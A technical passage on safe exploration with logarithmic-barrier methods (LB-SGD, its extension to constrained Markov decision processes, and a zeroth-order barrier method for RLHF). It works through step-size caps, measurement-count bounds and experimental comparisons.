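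A final cost within the limit can follow many violations during training. CSPO's average final cost on Ant was 24.5, just below the limit, but Belouadah and colleagues counted about 123 violations per run on that task. They also counted violations for five other methods with multipliers, but not for IPO or C-TRPO, and Milosevic and colleagues report only final costs in their results table. For the barrier methods in this section, the best evidence about safety during training is therefore Sikchi and colleagues' test of LBPO, which started from policies that were already safe.

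## From 2019: unknown limits and noisy measurements

Deep-learning methods such as IPO estimate their margins from noisy episodes, but they don't take shorter steps when those estimates are uncertain. LB-SGD, the method by Usmanova and colleagues introduced in the first section, does take shorter steps in that case. The name stands for logarithmic barriers with stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent using noisy estimates of the gradient.

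The learner has no formula for the objective or the constraints. It chooses a setting, runs the machine and gets noisy measurements of the objective and of the margin on each constraint. In the first-order version, it also receives a noisy gradient of each function. In the zeroth-order (or black-box) version, it has to estimate the gradients from the measurements. In both versions, the probability that at least one trial in the run breaks a constraint must be at most p.

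The group's first method, from 2019, handled only linear constraints. Estimating the coefficients of a linear constraint shows roughly where the limit lies everywhere, but a curved constraint can change beyond the measured settings. In 2020, the group therefore turned to a logarithmic barrier, adapting an algorithm that Oliver Hinder and Yinyu Ye had designed for exact measurements. The number of measurements in the group's proof grew as d³/ε⁹, where d is the number of settings to adjust and ε is the target accuracy. For LB-SGD, which followed in 2022, the number grows as d²/ε⁷ when the functions are smooth.

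### What the learner must know in advance

LB-SGD needs an upper bound M on the **smoothness constant** of each function, the most its slope can change per unit change in the decision. Suppose the limit is x² ≤ 1 and the machine is at x = 0, where the slope is zero. The true constant is 2. A learner that assumes 0.5 would calculate that moving to x = 1.4 uses about half the margin, but 1.4² is 1.96, almost twice the limit. Overestimating M is safe and only shortens the steps.

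The learner must also know the noise level σ of its measurements, and the proof assumes that large errors are very rare, as they are with a normal distribution. If the true σ is twice the assumed one, a confidence bound meant to fail at most once in 10,000 estimates may fail once in ten. The noise in the values must average out to zero, but the gradients may have a small bias if a bound on its size is known.

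The learner also needs a starting point known to satisfy every constraint by a margin of at least β > 0.

The last important assumption is an **inward direction**. Wherever one or more margins are small, there must be a direction that increases all of them at once, each by at least l per unit of distance. Two limits on opposite sides of a very narrow corridor violate this assumption, because moving away from one means approaching the other. The learner would still be safe in such a corridor, but it might stop making progress. If all the constraints are convex, the safe start guarantees an inward direction, with l at least β/(2R), where R is the width of the feasible region.

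### One step of LB-SGD

Write η for the barrier parameter, as before. At each step, the learner does the following.

1. It measures the current setting n times and averages the results. This gives a measured margin ŝ_i and a gradient G_i for each constraint, and a gradient G₀ for the cost.
2. It estimates the gradient of the barrier objective as g = G₀ + η Σ G_i/ŝ_i.
3. It calculates a pessimistic margin, s_i = ŝ_i − (σ/√n)√(log(1/q)), where q is the failure probability allowed for a single estimate.
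4. It calculates θ_i, an upper bound on how fast constraint i can change along the direction of g. This is the size of the component of G_i in that direction, plus an allowance for noise and bias.
5. It moves in the direction of −g. The length of the move is the smallest of s_i/(2θ_i + √(s_iM_i)) over all constraints, or ‖g‖/K if that is smaller, where K = M₀ + 10η Σ M_i/s_i + 8η Σ θ_i²/s_i².

The first cap in the last step keeps the machine safe. A move of length r can raise constraint i by at most θ_i r + M_i r²/2. The cap keeps this rise below half of the pessimistic margin, so no constraint loses more than half of its margin in one step. Discrete-time control barrier functions impose a similar condition on a machine's state.

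Hinder and Ye's algorithm and the 2020 method capped each move at the margin divided by 2L, the simpler rule from the first section. For the limit x² ≤ 1, L is 2, so at x = 0 that rule allows a move of 0.25. The new rule allows 0.71, which uses half the margin. Near the limit, where the slope is close to its maximum, the two rules allow moves of almost the same size.

The second cap, ‖g‖/K, ensures that each step lowers the barrier objective, provided the gradient is accurate enough. K is an upper bound on the objective's curvature along the move, and it has to allow for the barrier's curvature quadrupling if a margin halves.

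Measurement noise shortens the longest safe move. Suppose a machine with the limit x ≤ 1 is at x = 0.9. The learner uses M = 1 because it hasn't been told that the limit is linear. With σ = 0.02, it takes 100 measurements, which average to a margin of 0.1. For a run of 100 steps with p = 0.01, each step needs three estimates to be right, so the learner sets q to 0.01/300. The pessimistic margin is then 0.094. If the slope bound is 1.05, the longest safe move is 0.039, compared with 0.043 if every measurement were exact.

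The guarantee covers the whole run because the learner divides p among all the estimates. This requires relatively few extra measurements, since the confidence width depends on p only through the square root of a logarithm. In this example, reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires 45% more measurements for the same width.

### The toy problem with exact measurements

The toy problem from earlier sections was to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. With η = 0.01, the barrier objective has its minimum at x = 0.995. At x = 0, its slope is −3.99, so gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.3 moves from there to x = 1.20 in one step, beyond the limit.

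For LB-SGD with exact measurements and known smoothness constants, the first cap is half the margin s, and K is 2 + 0.08/s².

| Step | Margin before the step | Half of the margin | Cap from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.087 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

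The search halves its margin six times. At the seventh step, the curvature cap becomes the smaller of the two, and the search slows well before the limit. The next margins are 0.0114 and 0.0095. Near the minimum, each step removes about an eighth of the remaining distance, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 17 steps.

### Why noise matters more near a limit

The estimate of the barrier's slope contains G_i/ŝ_i, a ratio of two noisy quantities. This does little harm when the margin is large compared with the noise. For example, if the true margin is 0.1 and the error is 0.01 in either direction, 1/ŝ_i is 9.1 or 11.1. The average is 10.1, close to the correct value of 10.

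With a true margin of 0.02 and the same errors, 1/ŝ is 33 or 100. The average is 67, but the correct value is 50. The estimate is now biased because underestimating the margin raises 1/ŝ by more than overestimating lowers it. Averaging many such estimates would not remove the bias.

The estimate also becomes heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are fairly common. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the measured margin is negative about 2% of the time. The barrier term then has the wrong sign and pulls the machine towards the limit. A measured margin just above zero produces a very large push away from it.

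These errors can't cause an unsafe step while the confidence bounds hold, because the cap on the move applies in any direction. But if the pessimistic margin falls to zero, so does the longest safe move, and the search stops. The learner therefore has to average its measurements before it divides, and it needs more of them as it gets closer to the limit.

The toy problem shows how many measurements are needed. At the minimum for η = 0.01, the margin is about η/2, or 0.005. An error of e in the margin changes the barrier's slope by about ηe/0.005², or 400e. LB-SGD's proof for non-convex problems requires the error in the slope to be below η/4, so e must be below about 0.000006. If a single measurement has a noise level of 0.02, reaching that accuracy takes about 10 million measurements per step. Reducing η to 0.001 multiplies the number of measurements by 10,000, because the permitted error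 is proportional to η² and averaging n measurements reduces the error only by a factor of √n.

### Why the margins do not vanish

As the first section mentioned, the barrier keeps every margin above a fixed multiple of η, written cη here, with high probability if the measurements are accurate enough. Usmanova and colleagues' proof gives

c = ½ (l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m,

where m is the number of constraints and L is now a bound on the slopes of the cost and all the constraints. The argument has five steps.

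1. Divide the estimated gradient by η and split it into two parts. A is the true push of the constraints whose margins are below η. B is everything else, including the pull of the cost and the errors in the estimates.
2. The inward direction prevents the pushes in A from cancelling. The size of A is therefore at least l divided by the smallest margin.
3. The size of B is at most L(2m + 1)/η, since the cost and the constraints further away have bounded slopes.
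4. Once the smallest margin falls below lη/(L(2m + 1)), A is larger than B. The next step then cannot reduce the product of the small margins.
5. One margin in the product can still shrink while another grows. But none of them can be much larger than η, so the smallest can't fall below a fixed fraction of η. The exponent m appears because the product may contain all m margins.

This floor falls extremely fast as the number of constraints rises. The table shows c for the most favourable case, l = L, and for l = L/10.

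| Constraints | c if l = L | c if l = L/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |

For the 224 constraints of the particle accelerator in the first section, c would be below 10⁻⁷²⁹. The formula gives a worst-case bound, and the true margins can be much larger. In the toy problem, where L is 4 and l is 1, it guarantees a margin of 0.0001 for η = 0.01, but the margin never falls below 0.005 during the search.

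The rest of the theory depends on the floor. The guaranteed step size is roughly proportional to c² and the number of measurements per step to 1/c⁴, so the bound on the total number of measurements is proportional to about 1/c⁶. In the favourable case, going from one constraint to two multiplies that bound by more than a billion. The bounds in powers of ε below treat c as a constant. They describe how the number of measurements for a given problem grows with the required accuracy, but an engineer can't use them to estimate how many measurements a real experiment will need.

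### Counting the measurements

For non-convex problems, LB-SGD searches for an approximate KKT point. This is a feasible point with multipliers λ_i where the slope of the Lagrangian and each product of λ_i and the margin of constraint i are at most ε. If the barrier objective has a slope of at most η, setting each λ_i to η divided by the margin of constraint i meets both conditions with ε = η.

Since every margin is at least cη, the step size is at least some constant C times η. Until the search stops, the estimated slope is at least 3η/4. Together with the bound on errors, this ensures that each step lowers the barrier objective by at least about 0.09Cη³. The total possible decrease is limited, so the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/η³. Each step needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/η⁴, as in the toy problem, so the total number of measurements is at most proportional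 to 1/η⁷.

If the cost and the constraints are convex, the search needs only about 1/η² steps and 1/η⁶ measurements in total, and the result is close to the true optimum rather than just to a KKT point. In the strongly convex case, where the barrier objective's curvature is at least μ > 0 everywhere, the search needs about 1/η steps. It can also stop once the slope falls to about √(μη), so the learner can tolerate larger errors and needs only 1/η³ measurements per step.

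That last saving first appeared in the 2024 journal version, where Usmanova and colleagues used ideas from Ni and Kamgarpour's work on decision processes to reduce the total number of measurements to 1/ε⁴. In their 2022 preprint, they had run the method in rounds with a decreasing η and needed 1/η⁴ measurements per step, or 1/ε⁵ in total.

| Problem | Steps | Measurements per step | Total | Total without gradients |
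|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁷ | d²ε⁻⁷ |
| Convex | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | d²ε⁻⁶ |
| Strongly convex | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | d²ε⁻⁴ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. A tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the total by 10 million in the non-convex case, 1 million in the convex case and 10,000 in the strongly convex case.

In the convex cases, ε is somewhat larger than η. The earlier bound of mη on the suboptimality gap assumed that the solver had found the exact minimum of the barrier objective. LB-SGD only comes within η of the minimum value, which leaves a gap of at most

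η(m + 1) + ηm log(2mLRb/(ηβ)),

where b is the largest absolute value that any constraint takes in the feasible region. For the toy problem with x between 0 and 1, L = 4, η = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, this bound is 0.087, compared with 0.01 for an exact solver.

Without gradients, the learner picks random directions and compares the value a short distance ν away with the value at the current setting. It draws the directions uniformly from a sphere, so every trial is exactly ν away. The more common normal distribution would occasionally produce a trial arbitrarily far away. The learner chooses ν with the same kind of formula as the safe step, so these trials are also feasible with high probability.

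The distance ν has to shrink along with the margin, roughly in proportion to η. Dividing a noisy difference by a small ν amplifies the noise, so the error in the estimated gradient is about dσ/(η√n). Keeping it below η requires about d²σ²/η⁴ measurements. This has the same power of η as before but an extra factor of d², which is 400 for a machine with 20 settings.

### The price of safety

Usmanova and colleagues compare these totals with those of methods for problems where the constraints are known and only the objective must be learned. For convex problems, the best practical method they cite, by Francis Bach and Vianney Perchet, needs d²/ε³ measurements. Safety with unknown constraints therefore multiplies the total by 1/ε³, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.01.

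For strongly convex problems, Bach and Perchet's method needs d²/ε² measurements. The article also gives 1/ε³ here as the factor by which safety increases the number of measurements, but that factor matches the preprint's total. With the improved total of d²/ε⁴, the factor is 1/ε².

The non-convex comparison is less direct. LB-SGD needs d/ε³ times as many measurements as the method it is compared with, which needs d/ε⁴. However, the other method assumes that the learner can measure two settings with exactly the same noise, so that the noise cancels when it subtracts one measurement from the other. This is possible in a simulator, which can reuse its random numbers, but usually not on a real machine. Some of the extra measurements are therefore due to the type of measurement and not to safety.

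All these estimates of the extra measurements needed for safety compare proven bounds for particular algorithms. Usmanova and colleagues know of no lower bound for safe convex optimisation with unknown constraints, so a better algorithm, or a better proof for the same one, might reduce the extra measurements. In the strongly convex case, they removed a factor of 1/ε by changing the analysis and the number of measurements per step.

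### Comparison with safe Bayesian optimisation

The main alternative is **safe Bayesian optimisation**. The learner fits a Gaussian process to the cost and to each constraint, and tries only settings that are safe with high probability under the model. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best setting overall, whereas LB-SGD can end at a local optimum. The number of measurements SafeOpt requires also grows only as 1/ε², times a factor that depends on the model and on d.

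That factor can grow exponentially with d. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and choosing each new trial is a hard optimisation problem. A variant called LineBO reduces the computation by searching along one line at a time. The guarantee depends on the statistical model being right, just as LB-SGD's guarantee depends on M and σ.

Usmanova and colleagues ran all three methods on simulated test problems, with ten repetitions each. The first problem had a quadratic cost, upper and lower limits on every setting, and measurement noise of 0.001. The second used the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-convex test with a curved valley, inside two overlapping balls. The third had a bell-shaped cost and one quadratic limit. In all three problems, the best setting lay on a limit. When there were three or four settings, they replaced SafeOpt with a faster approximate version.

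| Problem | Settings | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost | 2 | 0.4 s | 8 s | 4 s |
| Quadratic cost | 4 | 0.8 s | 41 s | 213 s |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 0.3 s | 8 s | 27 s |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 0.3 s | 13 s | 63 s |
| Bell-shaped cost | 2 | 0.8 s | 13 s | not run |
| Bell-shaped cost | 20 | 2.7 s | 1,038 s | not run |

LB-SGD needs far less computing time than SafeOpt and LineBO because each step is a short calculation. On a real machine, though, measurements usually take much longer than computation, and LB-SGD needed fewer measurements only when there were more settings. With four settings, it needed fewer than both other methods on the quadratic problem. On the Rosenbrock problem, it did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

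LineBO had difficulty with 10 and 20 settings when the best combination lay on the limit. Near a limit, only a narrow range of directions leads to a better combination within the feasible region, and a random line is increasingly unlikely to fall in that range as the number of settings grows. LineBO performed well again when the researchers widened the limit so that the best combination lay well inside it.

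These runs didn't meet the conditions of LB-SGD's convergence theorem. On the quadratic problem, the method used one or two measurements per step. With two settings, a margin of 0.01 and p = 0.01 over 100 steps, the theorem would require almost 900,000. The researchers also lowered η during each run, which worked better in practice, and replaced very small or negative measured margins with a small positive constant. Using fewer measurements doesn't necessarily make the method unsafe, because the confidence bounds widen to compensate. But the article doesn't list the smoothness constants or confidence levels used, and its plots average the ten runs, which might hide a violation in a single run.

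*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, says that LB-SGD outperforms earlier safe Bayesian methods on high-dimensional tasks. In their article, Usmanova and colleagues compare the methods directly only on problems with up to 20 settings. They also test LB-SGD on a much larger problem, but don't compare it with a Bayesian method there.

### A robot with 588,400 parameters

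The larger problem was a Safety Gym navigation task in which the robot relies on camera images and must keep its expected total cost within a limit. The researchers combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, an existing learner that builds a model of the environment from images and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model. The policy had about 588,400 parameters.

They obtained a safe starting policy by training in two stages. The robot first learned to reach a large goal area, then a smaller one that was harder to reach. They checked that the first-stage policy was still safe on the second task without further training, though it was not very successful. The first stage began without a safe policy, so a real robot would have needed other protection during it.

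They compared LB-SGD with an augmented Lagrangian method in the second stage on three types of robot, with five random seeds each. With the Lagrangian method, the constrained quantity rose rapidly beyond its limit as soon as the task changed, because the learner had to find a new multiplier. LB-SGD kept the policies within the limit, but their final reward was slightly lower, which the researchers attribute to limited exploration. Constrained policy optimisation, trained separately for 10 million steps (100 million for the four-legged robot), did not satisfy the constraint on any task.

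This is a useful result for a barrier method at such a scale, but the proof doesn't cover it. The learner estimates costs and gradients from a neural network's predictions, so the estimates can be biased and their errors have no known bound. The article gives no smoothness constants for the task. According to the article, the inward direction exists automatically because there is only one constraint. Having one constraint rules out conflicts between constraints, but its gradient could still be close to zero near the limit, and then no direction would lead away from the limit at the required rate.

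### Local quadratic approximations

*Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative method that uses no barrier. The learner also starts from a strictly feasible setting and estimates how the constraints behave nearby. It uses these estimates and bounds on curvature to construct a region around the current setting that is certain to be feasible. It then moves to the point x in this region that minimises the cost plus μ‖x − x_k‖², where x_k is the current setting and μ > 0 discourages long moves. The search stops when a move is shorter than a chosen threshold.

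The learner can use most of its margin in one step. Suppose it faces the toy problem with exact measurements and assumes a smoothness constant of 1 for the constraint. A move of length r then raises the constraint by at most r + r²/2. If μ is very small, the learner goes to the edge of the region each time, and its margin falls from 1 to 0.27, 0.029 and 0.0004 in three moves. With the same assumption, LB-SGD would use only a third of its margin in the first move, and with η = 0.01 its margin would never fall below about 0.005. The faster approach requires the learner to solve a quadratically constrained problem at every step, whereas LB-SGD only evaluates a few formulas.

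A related method, *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs* (2023), uses similar local regions to decide how far to move in a chosen direction. It estimates gradients by changing one setting at a time by ν, which it keeps below the smallest margin divided by L√d so that the trials stay feasible. The gradient error is at most √d·Mν/2. This bound does not include measurement noise, which would add an error proportional to σ/ν. With a margin of 0.0004 and a noise level of 0.001, one could not tell from a single measurement whether the machine was within the limit.

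## From 2023: safe exploration in decision processes and language models

LB-SGD, the barrier method in the previous section, treats the machine as a black box and may end at a local optimum on non-convex problems. Ni and Kamgarpour applied it to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), whose structure allows a stronger result. They prove that if certain conditions hold, then with high probability every policy stays within the limits and the last one is close to the best policy overall.

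### Gradients from recorded episodes

The decision is now θ, the vector of the policy's parameters. Each step of an episode produces a reward and, for each constraint, another payoff, such as the negative of the energy used. As with LBPO, the discount factor γ gives later payoffs less weight. A constraint's margin is the expected discounted total of its payoffs minus the required minimum. The learner estimates the margin by running the current policy for n episodes and averaging the discounted totals.

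The learner can estimate gradients without trying neighbouring policies. For each recorded action, it uses its own policy to calculate the **score** ∇log π(a|s), the direction in which a change to θ raises the probability of action a in state s fastest. It multiplies each payoff by the sum of the scores of all actions up to that point, adds up these products within each episode and averages the totals across episodes. Following this gradient estimate makes actions that tend to precede high payoffs more likely.

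This has two advantages over the black-box version. Every policy the learner runs is an iterate, so a guarantee about the iterates also covers data collection. The number of episodes in the proof also does not explicitly depend on the number of parameters d, whereas the black-box version needs d² times as many measurements.

The smoothness constant M, which a black-box learner has to know in advance, follows here from the policy's formula. For payoffs between −1 and 1, it is

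M = (G² + G₂)/(1 − γ)²,

where G is the greatest possible length of the score and G₂ bounds how fast the score changes with θ. A tabular softmax policy has one parameter for each action in each state, and a higher parameter makes its action more likely. Ni and Kamgarpour set both constants to 1 for such policies, which makes M 200 for γ = 0.9 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99. A learner that looks further ahead must therefore take much shorter steps.

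The rest of the algorithm follows LB-SGD, including the pessimistic margins, the capped steps and the floor cη below which no margin falls.

### From a small gradient to a near-optimal policy

Let B be the barrier objective, the expected total reward plus η Σ log(margin). Ni and Kamgarpour prove a property called gradient dominance, which bounds how far a strictly feasible policy's reward falls short of the optimum:

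gap ≤ mη + (G/μ_F)‖∇B‖ + (√ε_bias/(1 − γ))(1 + Σ η/margin_i).

The first term is the bound for convex problems from the section on interior-point methods, even though this problem is not convex in θ. The proof has five steps.

1. The gap equals 1/(1 − γ) times the current policy's average advantage, taken over the states and actions that the best policy visits. The same identity holds for each constraint.
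2. Add the identities together, weighting constraint i by η/margin_i.
3. Replace each advantage with its best approximation as a weighted sum of the scores. The weights for the combined advantages are then F⁻¹∇B, where F is the average of each score multiplied by its own transpose. The approximation error produces the last term of the bound.
4. If every non-zero eigenvalue of F is at least μ_F, these weights have length at most ‖∇B‖/μ_F. This gives the second term.
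5. The best policy is feasible, so its own margins are not negative. Each constraint's contribution in step 2 is therefore at least −η, and moving all m of them to the other side gives mη.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to its parameters. With one state and two actions, if a softmax policy takes the first action with probability q, the non-zero eigenvalue of F is 2q(1 − q). This is 0.5 for q = 0.5, 0.02 for q = 0.99 and 0.0002 for q = 0.9999. A policy that has almost stopped trying an action gets almost no gradient from it, so a small gradient no longer implies a good policy.

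Ni and Kamgarpour show that softmax policies, including those based on neural networks, violate the condition on F as they become nearly deterministic. Restricting the parameters to a bounded set ensures that every action keeps some probability, but the best policy may lie outside that set. Gaussian policies, which suit continuous actions, satisfy the condition.

The **transfer error** ε_bias measures how badly the scores can approximate the advantages. It is zero for a tabular softmax policy and smaller for networks that can represent more policies. Because the margins can be as small as cη, even a small transfer error can matter. For example, with γ = 0.9, one constraint, ε_bias = 0.0001 and the most favourable c (about 0.11), the last term can reach 1.0, compared with a highest possible total reward of 10.

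### How the number of episodes grows

For general non-convex problems, LB-SGD may need about 1/η³ steps. In a CMDP, gradient dominance means that a policy far from the optimum has a large gradient, so it improves faster. Each update reduces the remaining gap to the optimum by at least a fixed fraction, which is proportional to μ_Fη², until the gap is close to its final size. The number of updates therefore grows only as 1/η², up to a logarithmic factor.

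Each update still needs about 1/η⁴ episodes. With η proportional to the target accuracy ε, the total is about 1/ε⁶ episodes, compared with 1/ε⁷ in the general case.

The primal-dual method C-NPG-PDA has a bound of 1/ε⁴, but it guarantees only that the average margin over all iterates is nonnegative. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration. They leave open whether a better algorithm could remove that factor.

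The bound also contains the factor (1/(1 − γ))^(10 + 12m). With γ = 0.9, this is 10²² for one constraint and 10³⁴ for two, so the theorem is useful for comparing growth rates but not for planning an experiment.

### When no direction leads inwards

The margin floor requires an inward direction, one that increases all small margins at once. Ni and Kamgarpour show what can happen without one, for example when minimising y subject to x ≥ −y³ and 2x ≤ y³. The feasible region narrows to a point at the origin, where the optimum lies and the gradients of the two constraints point in opposite directions.

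The barrier's optimum is at y = 6η, where the smaller margin is 162η³. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 shrinks this margin from 0.00016 to 0.00000016. The number of measurements per step grows as the fourth power of 1/margin, so it rises by a factor of 10¹². With an inward direction, it would rise by a factor of 10⁴.

In the worst case, the proof requires a number of episodes per update proportional to e^(4/η), a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷ when η = 0.1. With that many episodes, every policy still stays feasible with high probability. But the remaining result on reward covers only the average over all iterates, and it multiplies the effect of the transfer error by e^(1/η).

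### A test on a grid

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a grid of 36 cells. A simulated agent has to reach a goal while limiting how often it enters two groups of forbidden cells, and one move in ten goes in a random wrong direction. They compared it with IPO, which uses the same barrier with a fixed step size, and with RPG-PD, a primal-dual method whose proof covers only the last policy.

They report that all three methods stayed within the limits. IPO and RPG-PD did so only after manual tuning, whereas LB-SGD calculated its own step sizes. Well-tuned IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best reward. On a real machine, however, tuning step sizes by trial and error could itself violate the limits.

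After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD uses samples more efficiently. But LB-SGD ran 3,000 episodes per update and RPG-PD ran 800, so LB-SGD had used about 12 million episodes, almost four times as many as RPG-PD.

Even 3,000 episodes per update is far fewer than the theorem requires for η = 0.01. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that any of the methods may occasionally take a bad step. Their program then returns to an earlier policy, collects more episodes and takes a shorter step, but on a real system the bad policy would already have run.

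### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt and any earlier dialogue, and the action is the response. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a learning algorithm changes the language model to increase the predicted reward.

A model trained only to be helpful may also help with harmful requests. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, therefore trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and balances them with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also uses a multiplier but needs less memory. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference comparisons, so it needs two models instead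 of three.

Constraint violations during such training may harm nobody if the feedback comes from stored comparisons or reward models. They matter more if people have to read each intermediate model's responses. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may evaluate, inspect or deploy intermediate models. It requires every model that produces responses during training to satisfy the constraints, including those the algorithm runs only to estimate a gradient.

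Their method, zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG), learns from three kinds of binary judgment: whether a single response is acceptable, which of two responses is more helpful, and which is less harmful. It does not train a reward model.

### Margins from yes-or-no answers

Suppose a response's harmlessness exceeds the required threshold by x. Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of a judge calling it acceptable is a known, increasing function of x. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If a fraction f of the judges accept the response, the learner can invert this formula to estimate x as log(f/(1 − f)), which is about 1 when f is 73%. Averaging these estimates over many responses gives the policy's margin.

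A unanimous verdict would give an infinite estimate, so the method replaces the formula with a straight line beyond the largest values that x can take. In the synthetic test described below, a unanimous yes counts as about 7.7.

Small panels also bias the estimates. With that rule and eight judges, a response whose true excess is 0.3 gets an average estimate of about 0.4, because the occasional unanimous yes raises the average. With 64 judges, the average is about 0.305. The theoretical confidence interval allows for this bias, but the one in the synthetic test does not.

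Lenient judges are a more basic problem. If they all overrate harmlessness by 0.2, a policy with a true margin of −0.1 appears to have a margin of 0.1, and collecting more judgments will not reveal the error.

### Gradients from paired comparisons

To estimate a gradient, the learner moves the parameters a distance μ in a random direction v and runs both the original and the perturbed policy on the same prompt. Judges compare the two responses. The learner estimates a difference D from their votes, then averages (d/μ)Dv over N pairs. Chen and colleagues make two changes that reduce the noise in this estimate.

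First, both policies use the same random numbers. Suppose the original policy chooses a word with probability 0.60 and the perturbed one with probability 0.61, and both otherwise choose the same alternative. Each policy chooses the word if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that policy's probability. If they share the number, their choices differ only when it lies between 0.60 and 0.61, which happens 1% of the time, whereas separate numbers would make them differ 48% of the time, mostly by chance. In the proof, sharing random numbers reduces the number of pairs by a factor of roughly d/η.

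Second, every pair has its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an update, so the gradient estimate pointed along that direction however many pairs the learner collected. With 18 parameters, such an estimate is also typically about four times as long as the true gradient. It is right on average over many updates, but it can't show that a particular update is safe.

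### Why margins need more accuracy than gradients

The barrier's slope contains the term η × (gradient of the margin)/margin. Suppose η and the margin are both 0.01 and the margin's gradient is 1. An error of 0.001 in the gradient changes the term by 0.001, while the same error in the margin changes it by about 0.09.

Margin estimates must be accurate to order η² (see the previous section). Gradient estimates need only be accurate to order η, because the barrier multiplies their errors by η/margin, which stays constant when the margin shrinks in proportion to η.

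Chen and colleagues also divide by the pessimistic margin, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour's method divides by the measured one. If the measured margin is 0.10 and the confidence interval extends 0.04 either way, Chen and colleagues divide by 0.06, which makes the push away from the limit two-thirds stronger than dividing by 0.10 would. The cap on each step follows LB-SGD.

The perturbed policies must also satisfy the constraints. If no margin can change by more than L per unit of distance, keeping μ below cη/(2L) leaves every perturbed policy with at least half of the guaranteed margin cη. The proof assumes a safe starting policy and an inward direction, as before, and shows that every iterate and every perturbed policy is feasible with high probability.

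The reward result also relies on the Fisher matrix condition. Chen and colleagues allow all parameter values and give softmax policies as an example, but Ni and Kamgarpour showed that the condition fails when these policies are nearly deterministic. This weakens the near-optimality claim but not the safety proof, which doesn't use the condition.

### The number of judgments

Estimating the margins takes about 1/ε⁶ responses in total, the same rate as in Ni and Kamgarpour's method. Each response needs about 1/ε² judges, so there are about 1/ε⁸ judgments. Estimating the gradients adds about d³/ε⁵ responses and d⁵/ε⁷ judgments.

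Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms do not depend on d, but this helps only at extreme accuracy. Ignoring constants, the 1/ε⁸ term is the larger one only if ε is below 1/d⁵, which is 0.00003 for eight parameters. For a model with three billion trainable parameters, ε would have to be below about 1/(2 × 10⁴⁷).

### The synthetic test

Chen and colleagues first used a small simulated CMDP with six states, three actions and three constraints. The starting policy, which chooses actions at random, has a reward of 3.87 and constraint margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The best feasible policy has a reward of 5.31 and zero margin on all three constraints.

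The experiments compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that also learns from human feedback but guarantees only that the constraints hold on average. Each method ran for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds, using simulated judges. The low-noise setting had 64 judges per question, while the high-noise setting had eight and also fewer responses.

| Method | Noise | Infeasible iterates | Smallest margin of any policy run | Final shortfall in reward |
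|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG kept every policy feasible but gained much less reward than the primal-dual method. The starting policy was 1.44 below the optimum. ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of that gap with low noise and 35% with high noise, compared with 94% and 88% for the primal-dual method.

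The barrier itself accounts for little of this loss, since with η = 0.05 and three constraints its optimum should fall short by at most 0.15. Most of the rest probably comes from cautious steps, because ZO-LBPG never reached its stopping condition. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the low-noise shortfall from 0.58 to 0.48, and using separate random numbers raised it to 0.65.

When Chen and colleagues gave the primal-dual method shared random numbers, 64.1% of its iterates were still infeasible, so noisy gradients do not explain its violations. Its average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts, but the individual policies moved back and forth across the limit.

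An obvious remedy is to give the primal-dual method a stricter limit than the real one. In Ni and Kamgarpour's test, RPG-PD used a slightly stricter limit and carefully tuned steps, and it stayed within the real one. Chen and colleagues did not test this remedy, so their comparison doesn't show how much reward a primal-dual method would lose by staying within the limits.

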